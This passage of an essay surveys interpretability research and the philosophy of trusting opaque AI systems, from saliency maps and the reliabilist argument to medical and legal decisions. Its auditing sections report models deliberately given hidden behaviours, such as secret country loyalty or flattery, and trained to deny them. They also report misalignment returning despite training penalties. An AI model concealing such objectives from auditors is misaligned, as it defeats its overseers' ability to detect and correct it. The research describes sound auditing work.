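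Suppressing the features during training can also fail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work that penalised a model for using misalignment features. The misalignment came back in a second pass through the training data because the model had learned it in a way the penalty did not cover. The paper's own method, which blocks the relevant directions altogether, prevented this in the same test. A model may therefore have other ways to produce a behaviour besides the feature that controls it.

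### Looking for faults nobody has named

Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but developers would benefit more from a method that could reveal faults they did not suspect. Early tools for explaining image networks seemed to offer this. A saliency map, for example, is meant to highlight the parts of an image that affected the network's decision.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Saliency maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. Maps from other methods, including plain gradients and GradCAM, did change.

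*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the right answer. If an image contains a single bird, almost any map will highlight the bird, so a map that looks sensible is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts, using networks trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Three kinds of explanation could help a tester who already suspected the tag to confirm that a network used it. When the tester looked only at images without the tag, the explanations did not clearly reveal that the network relied on it. Saliency maps also often highlighted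 the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network that identified dog breeds. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, so the explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. Even after a warning, only people who used a method that tests for named concepts rejected the network, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured explanations differently and argued that some may detect unknown shortcuts. Testing on images from another source, which exposed the fault in the pneumonia network, doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut.

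Sparse autoencoders have had some success in exposing flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmless from harmful requests detected question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions. The team corrected the data before the main comparison, which helped the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used simpler methods to find similar problems in datasets.

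### Auditing models with planted secrets

In a more direct test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams with different kinds of access search a language model for a hidden objective. The results don't show how much access to the model's internals helped apart from the training data, because teams had access to both. A later benchmark makes a cleaner comparison by giving the same investigator one extra tool at a time.

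Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* from 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was further trained not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

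The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools were external and used another language model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. The most successful tool, which had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, raised the rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Internal tools helped mainly with models that were easier to audit. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% with an internal tool on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

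The comparison somewhat favored the external tools. The best of them could write new prompts to follow up a suspicion, while several of the internal tools read activations from the same 50 general prompts. A secret loyalty to one country may not show up in the activations unless a prompt asks about that country. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the internal tools.

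The external tools may also have benefited from models that mention their faults. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar experiment on models deliberately given biases on clinical questions. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its answers, the more often an auditor succeeded with external tools alone (correlation 0.79). Internal tools would be most valuable for a model that never reveals its faults in its answers, but they have not yet been shown to work on the hardest cases. In *AuditBench*, tools that helped with easier models often made results worse for models with the stronger training against confessing. The best external tools also lost most of their advantage on models that were trained on example conversations and then given this training.

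### The dispute over interpretability

Dario Amodei argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that people need to understand AI models before the models become extremely powerful. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive, and he feared that capabilities were advancing faster than the research. His argument is strongest for models that can recognise tests. It gives a reason to do the research but doesn't show that a reliable scan is possible.

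Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the mechanistic approach a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They doubted that anyone could reduce a system as complex as a language model to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow, and thought the results so far were poor for the effort. They preferred to start with broad patterns in the activations and work down. The success of linear probes fits this view, since a probe can be accurate even when nobody can explain the mechanism. But the "toxic persona" feature is a partial counterexample, because a sparse autoencoder helped researchers find a cause they could manipulate.

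Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind report, takes a more pragmatic position. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. So they chose a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and compared the sparse autoencoder with the best simple method they could build. The result was disappointing, and the team gave this research lower priority but kept the tool for investigating puzzling failures. They acknowledge that one bad result might have come from an unsuitable task, but other groups had found similar results for steering and other uses.

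Their approach is the most useful for someone choosing a method now. Prompting steers models better in the direct comparisons, and locating a fact inside a model has not helped to choose where to edit it. Probes are already worth using for monitoring because they need little compute and are about as accurate as much larger monitors. To find unknown faults, a developer should start with varied prompts and new test conditions, then use internal tools to investigate what remains unexplained. The office worker can't use internal tools if the company keeps its model's weights private, but she would probably lose little by relying on her 400 emails to study the wrong dates.

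## Whether reliance without explanation is justified

The office worker can accept the model's dates for ordinary emails and check the rest, and this will usually work well. That does not settle whether she is justified in believing a date when nobody can explain how the model produced it. The question also matters to people who never chose to use a model, such as a patient whose mammogram is read by one or a prisoner whose risk is scored by one.

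### The reliabilist argument

Reliabilists think that she can be justified. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that leads to true beliefs most of the time.
2. A process can be reliable even if nobody can explain how it works.
3. Some learned systems are reliable at some tasks.
4. Therefore, people can be justified in believing the outputs of those systems on those tasks, even if nobody can explain how the systems work.

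*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first two premises with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert is justified, because the novice guessed, yet the expert could not describe how her brain matched the bird to her memories of other birds. Smart and colleagues think most people who use machine learning already reason like this, whether or not they have heard of reliabilism.

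The third premise is a factual claim that tests can support, within the limits of the rule of three. The first is more controversial. In its strict form, it doesn't require the expert to have any evidence that her process is reliable. This is a problem for someone choosing a model, because the owners of good and bad untested models have the same grounds for confidence. Anyone deciding whether to use a system therefore needs signs that it is reliable.

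### Signs of reliability outside the algorithm

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, tries to describe these signs. His theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. By "reliable" he means that the algorithm tends to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is evidence of reliability but not the same thing. He sorts evidence of reliability into three types of "reliability indicator": the algorithm's technical performance, its use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people.

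One of his examples is a BenevolentAI system that researchers used to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system's technical performance was promising because it used a search method with a good record, and its designers had built in known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists then objected that baricitinib might weaken patients' defences against viruses. The researchers accepted that the drug could be unsuitable for some patients, and further laboratory tests supported their main claim.

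None of this required anyone to trace how the program got from its data to baricitinib. A tester needs only outputs and correct answers to measure accuracy, and critics can test the drug without examining the program. The second type of indicator requires some knowledge of what the designers put into the system, so it fits language models less well, because nobody chose most of what they learned. Durán accepts that a system without built-in scientific knowledge can produce justified results, but only if experts assess them afterwards, for example in clinical trials.

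Durán also gives a case where a high score did not justify believing a network's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán denies that this justified calling anyone a criminal because of their face, since whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to research on either. The difference might also have come from how the photographs were collected, much as the pneumonia network was partly recognising hospitals.

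### Reliable over which cases?

Every output belongs to many classes of cases, and a system may be reliable over one class but not over another. The office worker's model got 12 of 200 dates wrong, but 9 of those errors came from the 30 emails that mention several meetings. If it now gives her a date from an email about two meetings, the process that produced the date could be described as having a 6% error rate or a 30% error rate. Philosophers call the question of which description to use the generality problem.

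Her answer affects what she should do. Suppose that accepting a correct date unchecked saves her one minute and accepting a wrong one loses her 30. Accepting all 200 dates would save 188 minutes and lose 360, so she would do better to check every email. Accepting only the 170 dates from simpler emails would save 167 minutes and lose 90, a net saving of 77 minutes.

She could keep dividing the emails by sender, length or language until each class contained a single email, on which the model is either right or wrong. Calling the process reliable would then mean nothing. She could sensibly stop at the narrowest class that she can recognise before she knows the right answer and that still contains enough tested cases. If she has tested only five emails from one client and found no errors, the error rate for that client could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Durán quotes the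 philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who also thinks that a claim about reliability requires a method for choosing the range of cases.

This reply solves her practical problem, but reliabilists may not like it, because it makes justification depend partly on what the user can notice and not just on the process that produced the belief. Dragonflies show what can happen when a user can't tell where a method works from where it fails. They find water by the way it polarises light, which works well over ponds. But as Smart and colleagues point out, oil polarises light more strongly than water, so dragonflies also land in pools of oil and get stuck.

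Durán accepts that some systems are only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, although he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. This disagreement means that hospitals there could not rely on the American results, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

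Paul Humphreys made the related objection that counting errors ignores how serious they are. Suppose a face-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect but once places an innocent person at a crime scene. Humphreys thought that one such error could be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable, even though its accuracy has hardly changed. Part of his objection concerns what people should do, and the office worker's calculation can account for this by giving serious errors more weight. But a serious error can also be evidence about the other outputs. If the expert bird-watcher calls a duck a flycatcher, her companions have reason to doubt her earlier identifications, because she may not have been doing what they thought.

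Durán replies that these errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, so people can suspend their trust until they have dealt with the problem. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket. A number for the rocket's horizontal speed was too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Investigators could find that mistake in the code, but after a serious error by a learned system, they may find only the conditions under which it fails.

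### Are learned systems like instruments?

People sometimes defend opaque models by comparing them to scientific instruments. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could explain how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists knew about pH. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) agrees that relying on these instruments was justified but argues that deep learning models are different.

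A mercury thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, which connects the reading to the temperature whether or not the user understands the process. A computer simulation has no such physical connection to its subject, but people chose its equations and can justify them. A trained network also lacks a physical connection to its subject, and nobody knows what general principles its calculation follows.

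Duede argues that a network also differs from a human expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept the theorem because a respected mathematician proved it, and other mathematicians can check the proof. Nobody can check the reasons for a network's output, even if there are any. A good test score doesn't make up for this, because models with equal scores can behave differently in use, and the test may have missed cases that seem unusual but turn out to be fairly common.

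Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, but on grounds philosophers have yet to work out. His contrast between deep learning and instruments may be too sharp. A network with fixed weights follows the same calculation every time, much as mercury always expands in the same way. However, the patterns it learned can stop matching the right answers. Early users of telescopes and litmus also had to test them to find their limits. A network can fail in many more ways than a thermometer, so it needs broader testing and, where possible, an independent check.

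In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) consider the use of machine learning at the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The telescope's data are so sparse that many different images would fit them, so researchers look for features that several methods agree on. The analysis is slow, and an image based on observations from 2018 appeared only in 2024. Machine learning could speed it up, but Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods independently check the results. In those cases, they see little need for the neural network to be explainable.

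Making the checks independent can be hard. Researchers may train a network on simulations of the hot gas around a black hole, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that the simulations for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are also opaque. Two networks trained on the same faulty simulations could agree and both be wrong.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, gives two examples. Aspirin dates from the late 19th century, but scientists could not explain how it worked until the late 20th, and the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still lists its mechanism as unknown. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors are right to use such treatments when there is good evidence that they work, and that medical AI should meet the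 same standard. Some designers of early expert systems wanted programs to justify their advice using a causal model. Medicine often has no complete causal model, so this requirement would rule out much of what doctors already do.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson set a higher standard in 2007. They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome, such as a trial result, and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a hidden common cause, and a real mechanism may be outweighed by another that works against it.

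The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a plausible mechanism can lead doctors to prescribe drugs that kill patients. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives, and many prescribed them. In the late 1980s, the CAST researchers chose patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Deaths were more common among patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than among those taking a placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

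CAST is evidence against trusting a mechanism without a trial, but it doesn't refute Russo and Williamson, who ask for both. Their standard doesn't clearly rule out learned systems. In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, nobody could explain how Transpara calculated its scores, but part of the mechanism was clear. The system marked a suspicious area, a radiologist looked at it, and further tests showed whether there was a cancer. A doctor may need to understand how a system's output helps the patient without needing to understand the network's neurons.

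London's argument covers only systems that researchers have tested as carefully as a drug. For many medical models, the only evidence is a good score on stored data, which is more like showing that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats than showing that it saves lives. A company can also replace a model overnight, whereas aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago.

### Models that people can read

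The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as a short list of rules or a points system that someone can read in full. She distinguished this from explaining a black box afterwards, often by building a simpler model that imitates it. An imitation that agreed with the original for everyone could replace it, but if the two agree for 90% of people, the other 10% get an explanation that implies a different decision from the one they received.

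One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder note that its opacity comes from the company's secrecy, since the documentation suggests that the program is simple enough to understand. Rudin and her colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences could predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

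Many researchers assume that a readable model will be less accurate. Rudin disputes this, especially for data made up of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification gives her some support, because if many different models fit the data equally well, one may be simple enough to read. But such a model may not exist for every task. For images and language, the most accurate systems are still large networks that nobody can read in full.

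A readable system may be worth some loss of accuracy if it helps people correct its errors. Suppose an opaque system is wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients, and doctors catch 16 of the errors, which leaves 64. A readable system is wrong about 110, but doctors can see its reasons and catch 55, which leaves 55. The less accurate system then leaves nine fewer errors. That advantage would disappear if seeing the reasons also led doctors to overrule nine correct answers, so hospitals would have to test doctors and the system together.

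Reading a model's rules can be especially useful when the test data don't reveal its error. Durán discusses a system for predicting pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, probably because hospitals had given these patients more intensive care. If a hospital used the system to decide whom to send home, these patients would lose the care that had kept them safe. A doctor who could read the rule would object to it, even though it would score well in a test on the stored records.

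### Reasons for the person affected

Even an accurate system may fail to give people the reasons they deserve. Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify a belief, but not a decision that changes someone's life. They argue that people must be able to challenge such a decision and hold someone accountable for it. A defendant can tell a judge about extenuating circumstances, but he can't argue with a risk score. Suppose the police later rearrested 60% of 10,000 people with records like his. That figure may be correct without explaining why he in particular would reoffend.

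Judges also generalise from earlier cases, and they may not know everything that influenced them. But a judge can give reasons for a sentence, and an appeal court can examine whether those reasons support it, even if the reasons omit some of what influenced the judge.

Smart and colleagues propose a human process around the model, in which people can dispute its outputs and its designers and users remain responsible. They do not conclude that courts have to examine how the model works inside. Their proposal works well for some complaints. If a bank refuses someone a loan because its records include a debt she has repaid, the bank can correct the records and run the model again without explaining how the model works.

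The process works less well if the records are right but the applicant thinks the rule is unfair. The bank could change one detail of her application at a time and tell her, for example, that the model would have accepted her at a different address. This gives her something to challenge, but it may take many tests to reveal the whole rule, while a readable points system would show it directly. The process also fails if the employee who hears her appeal always follows the score. Accuracy cannot make up for this, because she is asking whether the bank treated her fairly, not whether she was likely to repay.

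### Intellectual debt

People could assess every system separately and still miss the risks of using them together. In 2019, Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they accept answers without looking for the theory behind them. He adapted it from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make more work later. For example, scientists took about a century to explain how aspirin works. Zittrain warns that intellectual debt is growing quickly in machine learning.

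Systems that work well separately can cause problems together when they respond to each other's outputs. In a hypothetical case, one online shop's program always charges 25% more than a rival for the same book, while the rival's program always charges 1% less than the first shop. Each time both programs update, the price rises by a factor of 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24. A £10 book would cost about £710 after 20 rounds. Either rule would look sensible in a test against a competitor with steady prices. Someone who could read both rules could predict the problem, but if both programs were opaque, the shops would discover it only by testing them together or waiting for it to happen.

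Debt also builds up when many people depend on the same system. If 500 hospitals used one model and an update made it miss a certain kind of tumour, they would all start missing it on the same day. Doctors could not discover the problem by comparing answers with another of these hospitals, because the model would make the same error at both.

Some of this debt may never cause trouble. The office worker can probably do without an explanation of how her model reads dates, as long as she keeps checking the results. Explanations are more valuable when a system's outputs feed into many other systems, or when people can no longer get the answer any other way.

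### Practical judgment

Someone who has to decide today can't wait for researchers to work out how a system works. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that good human judgment can reduce many of the risks. Their main example is a military commander, though they intend the argument to apply more widely. They think that, other things being equal, she should not use an opaque system, and should first consider using a more predictable one or giving the work to other people.

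One argument for relying on an opaque AI system is that judgment is a limited resource, which fatigue and overload can exhaust. Suppose a military commander can handle the current threat but would start making poor decisions if the enemy opened a second front. Handing some tasks to the system may then help her make better decisions about the rest. She should restrict where and when it operates and what it does, for example by allowing it to intercept only incoming missiles and drones. If she doesn't know enough about the mistakes it might make to set such limits, she should not use it.

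Wood and Rebera warn that human supervision doesn't guarantee control, since the supervisor may be too slow to intervene or too ready to trust the system. They want users to get to know a system through experience, as an animal handler gets to know an animal. This is plausible when errors are frequent and easy to see, but less so when failures are rare, because users have few chances to learn from them. Users' experience may also become outdated when developers retrain the model.

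The commander also has to assess how impaired her own judgment is, and she may be worst at this when she is exhausted. Her intuition is no more transparent than the expert bird-watcher's, so the reliabilist standard applies to it too. An army could test her intuition by running exercises in which the system sometimes fails and checking whether commanders notice.

### What the answer depends on

A system has to be more reliable when its mistakes do more harm. When a wrong date wastes 30 minutes, the office worker saves 77 minutes by accepting 170 dates unchecked. If a wrong date wasted an hour, she would lose 13 minutes by doing so, even though the model's error rate would be the same. A system can be less reliable when its mistakes are easy to reverse. If her colleagues confirmed every meeting the day before, a wrong date might waste only five minutes. She would then save 128 minutes by accepting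 all 200 dates, or 152 if she still checked the 30 difficult emails.

She can make these calculations only if she finds out about errors. She will probably hear about a missed meeting within days. But a parole board that keeps a man in prison because of a high risk score never learns whether he would have reoffended, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The only errors either one sees are those where it trusted someone it shouldn't have, so a system can be far too harsh without anyone noticing. A bank could find out by lending small amounts to a random sample of people its model would refuse, but a parole board has less freedom to experiment.

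Past results justify reliance only while conditions remain similar. If conditions change faster than a hospital can retest its model, the hospital should keep a person checking the outputs or stop using the model.

Measuring a model's accuracy doesn't settle what its users owe the people affected. An office worker who uses a model to look up a date doesn't owe anyone an account of how she found it. A woman whose mammogram is flagged as suspicious should learn how often such alarms are false, and further tests can show whether she has cancer without relying on the model. A court that gives a man a longer sentence owes him reasons he can dispute. If the court can't give those reasons because the model is opaque, it should use a model that people can read or decide without one.
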